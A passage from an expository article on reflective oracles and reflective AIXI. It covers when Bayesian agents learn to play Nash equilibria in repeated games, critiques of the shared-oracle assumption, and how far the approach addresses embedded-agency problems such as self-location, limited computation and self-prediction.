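Beliefs that meet the condition are hard to find. If each player holds a belief over some class of strategies, the best response to that belief should also belong to the class, because the other player will use it. The class of all computable strategies fails, since a best response to a mixture of them is in general not computable. The class of all strategies is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive weight.

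A small class of strategies can work, as Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), illustrates with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3/4 if they both cooperate and 1/4 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. The class consists of "grim trigger" strategies, which cooperate until a set date or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. One of these strategies has no set date and defects only after the other player does.

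Suppose a player is sure that the other will first defect on day 10. A reasonably patient player does best to defect on day 9, which earns a reward of 1 instead of 3/4 that day and changes nothing afterwards. This is also a grim trigger strategy, because once anyone has defected, both players expect defection forever and do best to defect as well. So whatever each player believes about when the other will first defect, their best responses are grim trigger strategies, and they either cooperate forever or defect forever from some day on.

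Adding tit-for-tat to the class of grim trigger strategies can put the best response outside the class. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. A player who thinks the other may be using it has a reason to try cooperating again after a defection. No grim trigger strategy does this, and tit-for-tat does it only if the other player cooperates first. Before reflective oracles, researchers knew only of small classes that contain their own best responses, such as the grim trigger strategies alone.

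The reflective class avoids this gap because it contains both the mixture over the class and an optimal policy against that mixture. In 2016, Leike and colleagues used these two facts to obtain a class that contains every computable strategy as well as the Bayesian agents that reason about the class.

They also stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then gives convergence in known repeated games. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, point out that the earlier paper neither constructed the required class of strategies nor proved that the theorem's conditions hold. The 2016 paper also claimed that all players must know that the others are Bayesian, which isn't necessary.

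The 2025 proof fills the gap by showing that the players meet the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Each player models every opponent with the dominant mixture ζ, here over strategies instead of environments. Together with the player's known payoffs, ζ defines an environment that a machine with the oracle can compute. The player's best response is therefore in the reflective class, and ζ dominates it. The theorem then implies that, for every ε > 0, with probability one the players' forecastable behaviour eventually stays within ε of the behaviour in some ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies.

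In Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future end up showing heads about half the time, even though a Bayesian player never needs to randomise. But the theorem doesn't imply that rational players should start at an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a rock, paper, scissors player whose opponent has usually chosen rock. That player may sensibly choose paper, and equilibrium play emerges only after both have learned.

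### How the class avoids the impossibility results

Two earlier results seemed to rule out a large class of this kind. John Nachbar showed in papers of 1997 and 2005 that, in repeated games such as Matching Pennies, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class contains all simple variations of its members, such as the same strategy with two actions swapped.
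- For every randomising strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Every player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The reflective class fails the condition on deterministic strategies. Leike proves this with a contrarian strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle for what the t-th machine in a list of all machines would do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, and at the step matching its position, the contrarian gives its action probability zero. So no deterministic strategy in the class can replace the contrarian throughout the game.

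Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found very simple games in which players almost never learn to predict each other and almost never come close to equilibrium. Their games add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected value. With these random amounts added, that happens with probability zero, so both players act deterministically. Either they fail to predict each other, or one of them fails to exploit a predictable opponent.

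Leike gives two reasons why the reflective class escapes Foster and Young's impossibility result. The first is that the class is countable and each member has positive prior weight, which excludes payoffs perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. The second is that the mixture includes machines that may never halt. The oracle assigns their missing probability, which leaves enough freedom to make the two values exactly equal. The first reason limits the scope of the convergence theorem more than it answers Foster and Young. Computable payoffs form a countable set, so a draw from a continuous distribution lands in it with probability zero. The theorem therefore covers every game that a program can specify, but not the typical game in Foster and Young's sense.

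### When the players do not know the game

Kalai and Lehrer's players know their payoff for every combination of moves, but reflective AIXI doesn't, and this can prevent convergence even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents who don't know they are playing Matching Pennies. Agent 1, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails forever. Agent 2 always plays heads. On average, agent 1 wins 2/3 of the rounds and agent 2 wins the rest. Neither ever adapts to the other's fixed pattern, although either could win every round by doing so.

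The cause is a dogmatic prior. Suppose agent 2 gives 99% of its weight to worlds that look just like the other candidates as long as it plays heads, but pay nothing ever again once it plays tails. Playing tails is then worth at most 0.01, while playing heads is worth about 1/3. Since both kinds of world give the same percepts to an agent that keeps playing heads, no evidence ever reduces the 99%. Agent 2 correctly estimates what it will earn by playing heads, but it is wrong about what it would earn by playing tails, which it never tries.

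Dominance doesn't help, because the agents already give the true world positive weight throughout. Knowing that the game is Matching Pennies would help, since none of its outcomes ends all future reward. Leike and colleagues conclude that no meaningful convergence result holds for Bayesian agents in unknown games without further assumptions about their priors.

Thompson sampling removes the problem by making the agent explore. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment for a while, then updates its beliefs and draws again. Each stretch is long enough to cover all but a small and shrinking share of the agent's discounted future reward. A dogmatic agent 2 would occasionally draw a world in which tails is safe, play tails, and find out that nothing terrible happens.

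The theorem of Leike and colleagues covers any game that a machine with the oracle can compute. If all players use Thompson sampling over the reflective class, then for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's policy at time t is within ε of a best response converges to 1 as t grows. The players need not know the rules, or even that other players exist. They may value the future differently and draw new environments at different times.

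In Matching Pennies, for example, playing at random guarantees an average reward of 1/2, so once both players are within ε of a best response, each expects more than 1/2 − ε. Their expected rewards sum to 1, so each also expects less than 1/2 + ε. Leike shows that both must then randomise almost evenly most of the time, because any predictable stretch would give the opponent a better response.

This convergence is weaker than in known repeated games, where, with probability one, play eventually stays close to equilibrium. Here the probability of a lapse at time t shrinks to zero, but lapses can continue forever at a falling rate. For instance, if they occurred independently with probability 1/t, there would be infinitely many. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long convergence takes.

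The theorem guarantees nothing about situations that never arise. If a player never defects, the others' reaction to a defection remains a guess, and the players may respond badly if one occurs. The equilibrium is therefore not subgame perfect, unlike the one between agents who know each other's code. Leike and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, because no agent can learn about parts of the world it doesn't interact with. Exploration can also permanently reduce the reward available to a player. The theorem compares a player with the best that is still possible given what has already happened, so a player whose experiment ends all future reward still counts as playing a best response.

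Convergence to an equilibrium does not imply cooperation. Permanent defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Leike notes that the outcome for two Thompson samplers depends on their priors and on chance.

Wyeth and colleagues' 2025 theorem adds a requirement that the prior's weights sum to one and that a machine with the oracle can calculate them to any accuracy. If the weights sum to less than one, Thompson sampling, like rejection sampling, can run forever. The oracle can complete a mixture's forecasts, but this doesn't yield a complete set of weights to draw from. Completing each weight separately might not help, because the results need not sum to one. The requirement excludes the standard weight 2^(−K), which the 2016 paper had allowed.

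### The common oracle

All these results assume that the agents share one oracle, and critics can object that this builds in the coordination the theory is meant to explain. In the game with A and B, suppose one player uses an oracle that makes everyone choose A and the other uses an oracle that makes everyone choose B. Both oracles are reflective, and each player responds optimally to what their own oracle implies about the other, but they choose different actions and get nothing.

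Wyeth and colleagues concede much of this. They describe a reflective oracle as a device that "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other, and write that Nash equilibria arise naturally only "insofar as it is natural to supply players with a common reflective oracle". In their conclusion, they find it "hard to see" what could justify the "(critical) assumption that all players use the same reflective oracle". They suggest, more speculatively, that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

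The objection is strongest for one-shot games between agents who know each other's code. There the oracle alone determines which equilibrium they play, and the theorem shows that equilibrium play is consistent but not how players would reach it. Learning agents depend on the oracle less. The reflective class contains every computable strategy, whichever oracle defines the class, so a reflective agent can learn to predict a computable opponent that has no oracle. The assumption of a shared oracle matters when the opponent is another reflective agent, whose strategy may fall outside the class if it uses a different oracle.

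The limit-computable oracle makes the assumption somewhat easier to meet. The search that produces it is an ordinary deterministic program, so agents that run the same search with the queries in the same order approach the same oracle without further contact. They would still have to agree on the search, and their approximations could differ at any finite time.

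## How far this solves embedded agency

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. AIXI is the usual example of an agent that is separate from its world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and compares them to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. A robot has no such clean boundary between itself and its world. It is smaller than its world, is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it, and can reason about and change itself.

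An embedded agent must represent a world that contains itself, model other agents as capable as itself, work out where in the world it is, cope with damage to its own hardware, and reason with limited computation. Reflective AIXI can model equally capable agents when they all share an oracle, but it only partly solves the problem of representing a world that contains the agent. Its answer to where the agent is depends on how programs describe locations. It does little to address hardware damage or limited computation.

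### A world that contains the agent

The two 2015 papers handle the first demand differently. In the game-theory paper, each agent is part of the world program, and it judges an action by substituting that action for its own output.

This rule avoids a problem that Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world may know that it will take the $5. It then assigns zero probability to taking the $10, so it can't calculate the expected value of taking the $10 without dividing by zero.

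Agents that rely on proofs can do worse. Suppose an agent looks for a proof that the $5 pays more, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If this statement has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The statement is then true, because the agent gets $5 and an "if" statement with a false premise is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement that provably follows from its own provability has a proof, so this one does, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5.

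With the substitution rule, the world program returns $10 for one output and $5 for the other, whatever the agent actually does, so the oracle must favour the $10. But someone outside the world has to mark which part of the program counts as the agent. Demski and Garrabrant say of decision problems in general that this step "is most of the work". Which part is marked also affects what the agents do, since exact copies defect against each other because each replaces only its own output. The agents in this paper also know the world program from the start and learn nothing.

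Reflective AIXI does learn, but it is only partly embedded. Its environment can contain any number of copies of the agent, but the agent itself still acts from outside through fixed channels. This separation matters less for prediction because, as Wyeth and Hutter note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a machine with the oracle can compute the probabilities of both the agent's actions and its percepts. Some machine in the class therefore generates the whole history, including the agent's actions. AIXI has no such guarantee, because its policy is in general not computable.

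Demski and Garrabrant give the oracle considerable credit on the second demand. They compare the problem to mapping a road whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. No definite map can be accurate, and the oracle gets around this by randomising. They call the oracle "a very general solution" to the grain of truth problem. They also value that it treats agents as computations like any others, whereas classical game theory puts agents in a separate category and assumes they know what the others will do.

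### Finding its own place

A hypothesis has to produce the agent's own percepts, so it must specify both a world and the place in it where those percepts arise. If a world contains several beings with the same experiences, each one's location gives a separate hypothesis with its own weight. A 2018 forum analysis applied this to several thought experiments in Nick Bostrom's book on anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from being one observer among many.

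In one of them, a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails, it creates one room with a black-bearded man in it. On heads, it creates two rooms, one with a black-bearded man and one with a white-bearded man. The rooms are dark, and everyone knows the set-up. How likely is tails, for someone who wakes up in a room?

Suppose the world without the coin takes n bits to describe. The coin adds one bit, and on heads one more bit specifies which room the percepts come from. The tails hypothesis is then n + 1 bits long and each of the two heads hypotheses is n + 2 bits long, so they get probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. If the lights come on and the man sees a black beard, the white-bearded case is ruled out, and the probability of tails rises to 0.5/0.75, or 67%. The self-sampling assumption, which divides each world's probability among its observers, gives the same results.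 The self-indication assumption also gives more weight to worlds with more observers, so it puts the probability of tails at 33% before the lights come on and 50% after.

The result assumes that the shortest programs describe a world first and then use extra bits to specify a location only when there is a choice. Nobody has proved this, and other conventions give other answers. Suppose instead that every hypothesis must specify how to find the observer, that "the first room" takes the same number of bits in both worlds, and that the second room takes five more. The weights are then in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1/32, and the probability of tails starts at about 49% and ends at 50%. More generally, the agent expects to be in a place that is easy to describe, which has no obvious justification.

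The choice of oracle can also affect what an agent does. Suppose pressing a button creates people who can't tell themselves apart from the presser. Creating them is bad for the presser, but they gain by pressing the button themselves. An agent can consistently reason "I press, so I am probably one of the created, so I should press" or "I don't press, so I am probably the original, so I shouldn't press." The oracle determines which reasoning the agent follows.

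### Damage to the agent's own hardware

Nothing that happens in the environment can change how AIXI or reflective AIXI computes its actions. A hypothesis can still describe some effects of damage. For example, it might say that after a certain accident the agent's actions have no effect and it receives no more reward. An agent that gave this hypothesis enough weight would avoid the accident. But the agent always plans as though it will choose optimally at every later step. It can represent damage to its own reasoning only indirectly, as a change in how its actions affect the environment, and the theorems apply only to an agent that remains undamaged.

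Completion removes one natural way to represent an agent's death. Meulemans and colleagues interpret the probability that a machine stops producing output as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. A reflective oracle reassigns that probability to ordinary percepts, so completed environments never end.

Memory causes a similar problem, because the agent's calculations start from its full, unaltered history. In the discussion of the 2018 analysis, one reader suggested a way to model memory tampering. The environment would start a new agent with the altered history, let it run, and pass its rewards back to the original. The original agent could then reason about having its memory altered, but the environment would be more complicated.

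Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Demski and Garrabrant object that the model defines intelligence through a superintelligent designer who chooses the agent from outside the world, a position no embedded agent can occupy.

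### Reasoning with limited computation

An agent smaller than its world can't hold a complete model of that world, let alone of every possible one. Even if it knew the exact laws and starting state of its universe, it might be unable to work out most of what follows from them. Demski and Garrabrant see this as a major gap in the reflective approach. Its agents, like AIXI, have unlimited processing power, so they know all the consequences of their beliefs.

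The 2015 papers acknowledge that real reasoners have no reflective oracle and must be uncertain about mathematical facts. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, since it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and no program can compute probabilities that respect all the consequences of a rich enough theory. Starting from imperfect probabilities and updating on each new proof doesn't reliably fix this, because the beliefs can then swing back and forth forever.

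Logical induction (Garrabrant et al., 2016) treats degrees of belief in mathematical statements as market prices. It requires only that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A program can compute such prices, and they often become accurate well before anyone proves the statements.

Wyeth and Hutter also regard unlimited computation as a serious limitation and say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat its own self-improvement. (An agent that already knows every consequence of its beliefs has no use for better reasoning.) They still call it "an excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach to embeddedness", mainly because its oracle is limit-computable, so a randomised program can approximate the agent.

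That is an advantage, but it doesn't close the gap, because the theorems on learning and equilibrium describe the exact agent, not what the program would do after a given amount of computation. Demski and Garrabrant expect approximations to fall short because they think an embedded agent has to solve problems that are "different in kind" from ideal Bayesian updating, such as how to learn when none of its hypotheses is true.

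### Agents that predict themselves

Several variants give the agent beliefs about its own behaviour. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps a second mixture, this one over policies, and updates it on its own past actions. At each step it picks the action with the highest value, assuming it will afterwards behave as this self-model predicts. Its past actions already reflect these one-step improvements, so the self-model learns to predict more of them, which in effect makes the planning deeper.

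This requires the mixture over policies to give weight to the policy the agent follows. That is the grain of truth problem applied to the agent itself, and Catt and colleagues left it open. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues solved it with reflective oracles, as did Meulemans and colleagues.

But accurate self-prediction does not guarantee good behaviour. The proof that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI also assumes, roughly, that an unusual action never leads to situations where the self-model does much worse than usual. Catt and colleagues conjectured that all reasonable hypothesis classes satisfy this condition, but Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture. For any fixed number of planning steps, they constructed a computable environment, and a programming language for measuring description length, for which the agent never converges to a best response. It fails because its prior is dogmatic,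 as in the Matching Pennies example. They did prove convergence for agents whose planning horizon grows without limit.

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent called joint AIXI, which drops this separation and treats its own actions as evidence about the world. It uses a single ordinary Solomonoff mixture to predict the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the programs that predicted that action, and so to their forecasts of the next percept.

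Without a reflective oracle, this can go wrong in a very simple environment, where the reward at each step is the bit the agent chose. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the full sequence of correct rewards falls to zero. They adapt the example from the string in which every even bit repeats the one before it. As with that string, rescaling the probabilities at each step helps, and the agent's forecasts then converge for every deterministic computable environment.

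In the failure case, an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose those actions itself. It is hard to rule them out, though, because the agent's behaviour can lie outside the hypotheses it considers. With a reflective oracle, those hypotheses include the agent's own behaviour.

### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues combined joint prediction with reflection in November 2025. Each hypothesis their agents consider is a "universe", a machine that generates the agent's actions along with its percepts. They built such agents with an ordinary reflective oracle and with a new device, the reflective universal inductor oracle.

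To define it, fix a prior weight w(M) for every machine M. Given an oracle O, let M(h) be the probability that M, using O, produces the history h, and let ρ be the mixture

ρ(h) = Σ(M) w(M) · M(h)

A query consists of a bit b, a history h and a rational number p. The oracle qualifies if it meets two conditions on every query:

- If ρ(b | h) > p, then O(b, h, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If ρ(b | h) < p, then O(b, h, p) = 0 with certainty.

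The oracle may randomise when the two numbers are equal. The same circularity remains, since ρ averages over machines that can query the oracle about ρ. But the queries are limited to the forecasts of this one mixture and can't be about the output of an arbitrary machine. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists for every prior that gives each machine positive weight and can be approximated from below by a program, including the standard weight 2^(−K).

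The new oracle leaves the missing probability of machines that never halt out of the mixture, instead of assigning outputs to them. The tradeoff is that all agents must use the same prior, and each machine must set a limit on its number of queries before every output bit without consulting the oracle. This query limit rules out exact planning over an infinite future, so the agents plan a growing number of steps ahead, with an error that shrinks to zero.

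The main theorem covers any number of these agents in any environment that a machine of this restricted kind can compute. For all ε and δ above zero, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents are in what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective correlated embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is within δ of the best response to its own beliefs, with its actions counted as evidence. Its forecasts of its own future history are also within ε of the true probabilities, apart from cases with total probability at most ε. ("Correlated" refers to the agents' private but related pasts.)

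This kind of equilibrium restricts behaviour very little. An agent's beliefs have to be accurate only about what actually happens, so it can believe anything about the results of actions it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policies, in any environment, form an exact equilibrium of this kind for some set of beliefs. The agents' behaviour therefore depends on their priors.

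In one example, two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but each cares only about the current round. A player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Each agent assigns prior probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself, and 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same pool of deterministic policies. Both have the same prior and break ties the same way, so they always make the same move.

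Let β be an agent's current probability that the other is a copy. If it is, cooperating earns 2 instead of 1. If it isn't, defecting earns 1 more whatever the other does. So the agent cooperates when β is above one half. Let mₖ be the probability that a policy from the pool defects in each of the first k rounds when its opponent does too. After k rounds of mutual defection, Bayes' rule gives

β = α / (α + (1 − α) · mₖ)

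With α = 0.2, β starts at 0.2 and both agents defect. Each further round in which their moves match makes coincidence a less plausible explanation. Once mₖ falls below 0.25, β passes one half, and both agents cooperate from then on. But if the pool contains so many unconditional defectors that mₖ never falls below 0.3, β stays below one half and both agents defect forever.

Cooperation therefore requires each agent to start with enough belief that the other is a copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues justify a large α by description length, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that every Solomonoff prior links the agent's policy to its environment, with no upper limit on the strength of the link. This doesn't prove that the link is strong enough in any particular game.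 The example also uses a simple pool of policies instead of the universal class, and gives both agents the same prior.

The agents can also cooperate without treating their actions as evidence. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent with ordinary causal beliefs, which doesn't know the rules of the game, can learn to cooperate at the same threshold. It only has to give probability α to the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. This hypothesis is false, since the agent's choice has no effect on the other player's, but the agent never observes anything that contradicts it. This α is harder to justify, because simplicity favours a world with two identical agents but gives much less reason to expect an environment that copies one's moves.
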